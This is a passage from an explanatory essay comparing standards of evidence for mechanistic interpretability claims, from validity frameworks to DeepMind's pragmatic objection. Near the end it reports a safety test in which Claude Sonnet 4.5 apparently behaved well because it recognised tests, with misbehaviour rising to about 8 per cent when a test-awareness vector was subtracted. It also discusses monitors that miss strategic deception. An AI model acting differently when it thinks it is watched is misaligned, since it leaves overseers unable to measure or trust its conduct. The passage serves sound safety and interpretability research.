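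### Five published requirements

Mechanistic Validity, published online, is the broadest framework. It divides the evidence for a claim about a circuit into five kinds of validity: construct (whether the supposed mechanism is a coherent thing), internal (whether it causes the behaviour), external (whether the result extends elsewhere), measurement and interpretive. A claim is only as strong as the weakest of the five. The checks include whether ablating a circuit for one task also damages unrelated tasks, and whether the score is stable when measured again.

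It also requires authors to declare a level of explanation. Mechanistic Validity's *Interpretive Validity* (2026) distinguishes three readings of "L9H9 is a name-mover": the head's activations affect the answer, the head carries out a copying step in an algorithm, or the head's function is to find and copy indirect objects. Each needs more evidence than the one before. But the page's example of a modest claim, that L9H9 is causally necessary for the task, is too strong given the ablation result.

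The framework's case study rates the circuit as "causally suggestive", which seems about right, but it applies the rules unevenly. It accepts the claim about the circuit's algorithm as matched to the evidence, although the framework requires an interchange intervention for such a claim and the case study itself later says that there is no valid evidence at that level. It also treats the 87 per cent that the circuit keeps on its own as the loss from ablating the circuit, which shows that using a checklist doesn't replace checking what each number measures.

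Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, are stricter about intermediate steps. They treat an explanation as a program that should match the network step by step. One function, α, translates activations into the program's symbols, and another, γ, translates symbols back into activations. If tᵢ(x) is the network's state after step i and hᵢ(x) is the program's, their first axiom requires

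P(αᵢ(tᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(x)) ≥ 1 − ε

for every step. The second axiom tests each step separately, starting from the network's own previous state. The third and fourth put the program's results back into the network, first for all the steps so far and then for one step at a time, and require the same final output. All four hold only for a stated input distribution, and researchers can estimate the error rate ε with an exact interval.

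Testing each step separately isn't enough, because errors can add up. If each of 12 steps is wrong on up to 5 per cent of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on as many as 60 per cent. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known analysis of a network that does modular addition did not test for accumulated error. They applied their axioms to that network and to a two-layer transformer that solves small logic problems. The axioms suit complete explanations of small models, but they are hard to apply to a claim about one attention head, and people must still judge whether the program is understandable.

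Bugaud (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, also sets an order for testing a claim. Researchers first register a prediction and test it on models they haven't seen, then intervene with controls and at several strengths, and finally check whether the claim holds under new conditions without retuning anything. Bugaud tried this on a mechanism in small recurrent networks. On 300 new models, a registered test was right in 97.8 per cent of the cases it flagged and found 92 per cent of those it should have flagged. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed their registered thresholds, a kind of result papers seldom report. The method is for claims about populations of models, so it would suit "models of this type develop name movers" better than a claim about head 9.9.

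Lee and colleagues ask that findings about a model's internals predict failures before anyone sees them, which is a more ambitious standard, though they set no thresholds. Their main example is a translation model trained on texts in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that drives the masculine article could stand for "doctor" or for "male", and no sentence like those in the training data can separate the two. The two readings lead to different predictions for a sentence about a female doctor, so a reviewer should ask for a test on such a sentence.

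Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write the attribution method, the permitted interventions and the tolerance into the definition of an interpretable model. The variables in the explanation must be part of the computation. If the attribution predicts a change Δ̂ in an output score and the intervention produces a change Δ, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

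must hold for a stated tolerance ξ. If an attribution gives a concept 1.5 points and ξ is 0.2, removing the concept has to lower the score by between 1.3 and 1.7. The model must also have met such interventions in training, people must find the concept's description accurate, and the explained part must cover a stated share of the output.

By this standard, adding up the effects of single ablations is a poor explanation of GPT-2's name circuit. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, and their definition fits the company's model, Steerling-8B, which adds up contributions from labelled concepts. A model built this way easily achieves exact agreement, so its labels need more scrutiny. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" might also carry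 information about gender, and the contributions would still add up exactly.

| Source | What it demands that the other four omit | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Validity | A declared level of explanation; damage to unrelated tasks | Numerical thresholds |
| Palumbo and colleagues | A match at every intermediate step, including accumulated error | Whether people can understand the program |
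| Bugaud | A registered prediction on unseen models; sample sizes | Claims about a single model |
| Lee and colleagues | Forecasts of failures that nobody has observed | Procedures and thresholds |
| Madsen and colleagues | Interventions that the model met in training; a minimum share of the output explained | Models trained in the usual way |

Mechanistic Validity also lists invariance as a criterion, but its case study tests it only across prompt templates. Researchers who want to know whether a number stays the same when the weights are rewritten still need Yao, Li and Liu.

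### The pragmatic objection

All this takes time, and some of the most useful results came without it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made this case in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), announcing that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. The team now picks a practical goal, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest method first. Its reasons include self-repair, which it thinks prevents researchers from getting clean information from causal interventions.

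The team's main example is a safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and did better than sparse autoencoders, despite the large research effort put into them. The team concludes that "we do not need to achieve deep understanding to do impactful work".

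Joshi and colleagues doubt that success on a stand-in task automatically carries over to other settings. They cite model edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and steering vectors and probes that fail on unfamiliar inputs. They accept that such methods may be good enough for exploration, but argue that engineers working on safety-critical systems have to ask why a method works and when it will stop working. Engineers can work out what to check if the method's assumptions are stated.

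Both sides cite the same failure. The DeepMind team had expected probes built on sparse features to generalise better to new kinds of input, but they mostly didn't. The team takes this to show the value of practical tests, and says it learned far more from them than from reconstruction scores. Joshi and colleagues argue that the failure was predictable because the training data had never determined which features should generalise. Both points seem right. The practical test exposed the failure without any theory of identification, but it doesn't show which inputs the next probe will fail on.

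The team is also stricter than its slogan suggests. It warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. It recommends testing on other distributions and says that research aimed at understanding should make falsifiable predictions. All of these points concern scope and failure modes. The objection is strongest against requiring a unique or complete explanation, which many uses don't need.

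### When a light statement is enough

A light statement gives the operator, the scope and the measured result, and makes no claim about mechanism. It is enough when people can check the outcome directly. An engineer who prunes heads to save memory can measure the smaller model's accuracy. A researcher who browses heat maps or features for ideas will test the ideas separately. A detector for spam or sentiment needs only good accuracy on realistic new texts. Joshi and colleagues note that simple classification still works after any invertible linear remixing of the features, so the individual features needn't be identifiable.

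A claim needs the full statement when nobody can observe the outcome in time, or when it covers more than the observed outcome. An auditor who says that a model ignores gender is claiming that no route carries the information, and an attention map that shows no use of gender can't prove this. An engineer who claims to have removed a dangerous ability is also making a claim about every route, because a backup component may take over. A deception monitor may be used on a model whose behaviour differs from every example in the benchmark.

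The Sonnet experiment supports the light statement "Subtracting this vector raised the measured rate from 0 to about 8 per cent on these tests". Concluding that "the model misbehaves 8 per cent of the time when it doesn't suspect a test" also requires assuming that subtracting the vector removed the suspicion entirely and changed nothing else that affects behaviour. The DeepMind team describes the intervention as only a partial fix and names side effects as a core difficulty in this kind of work.
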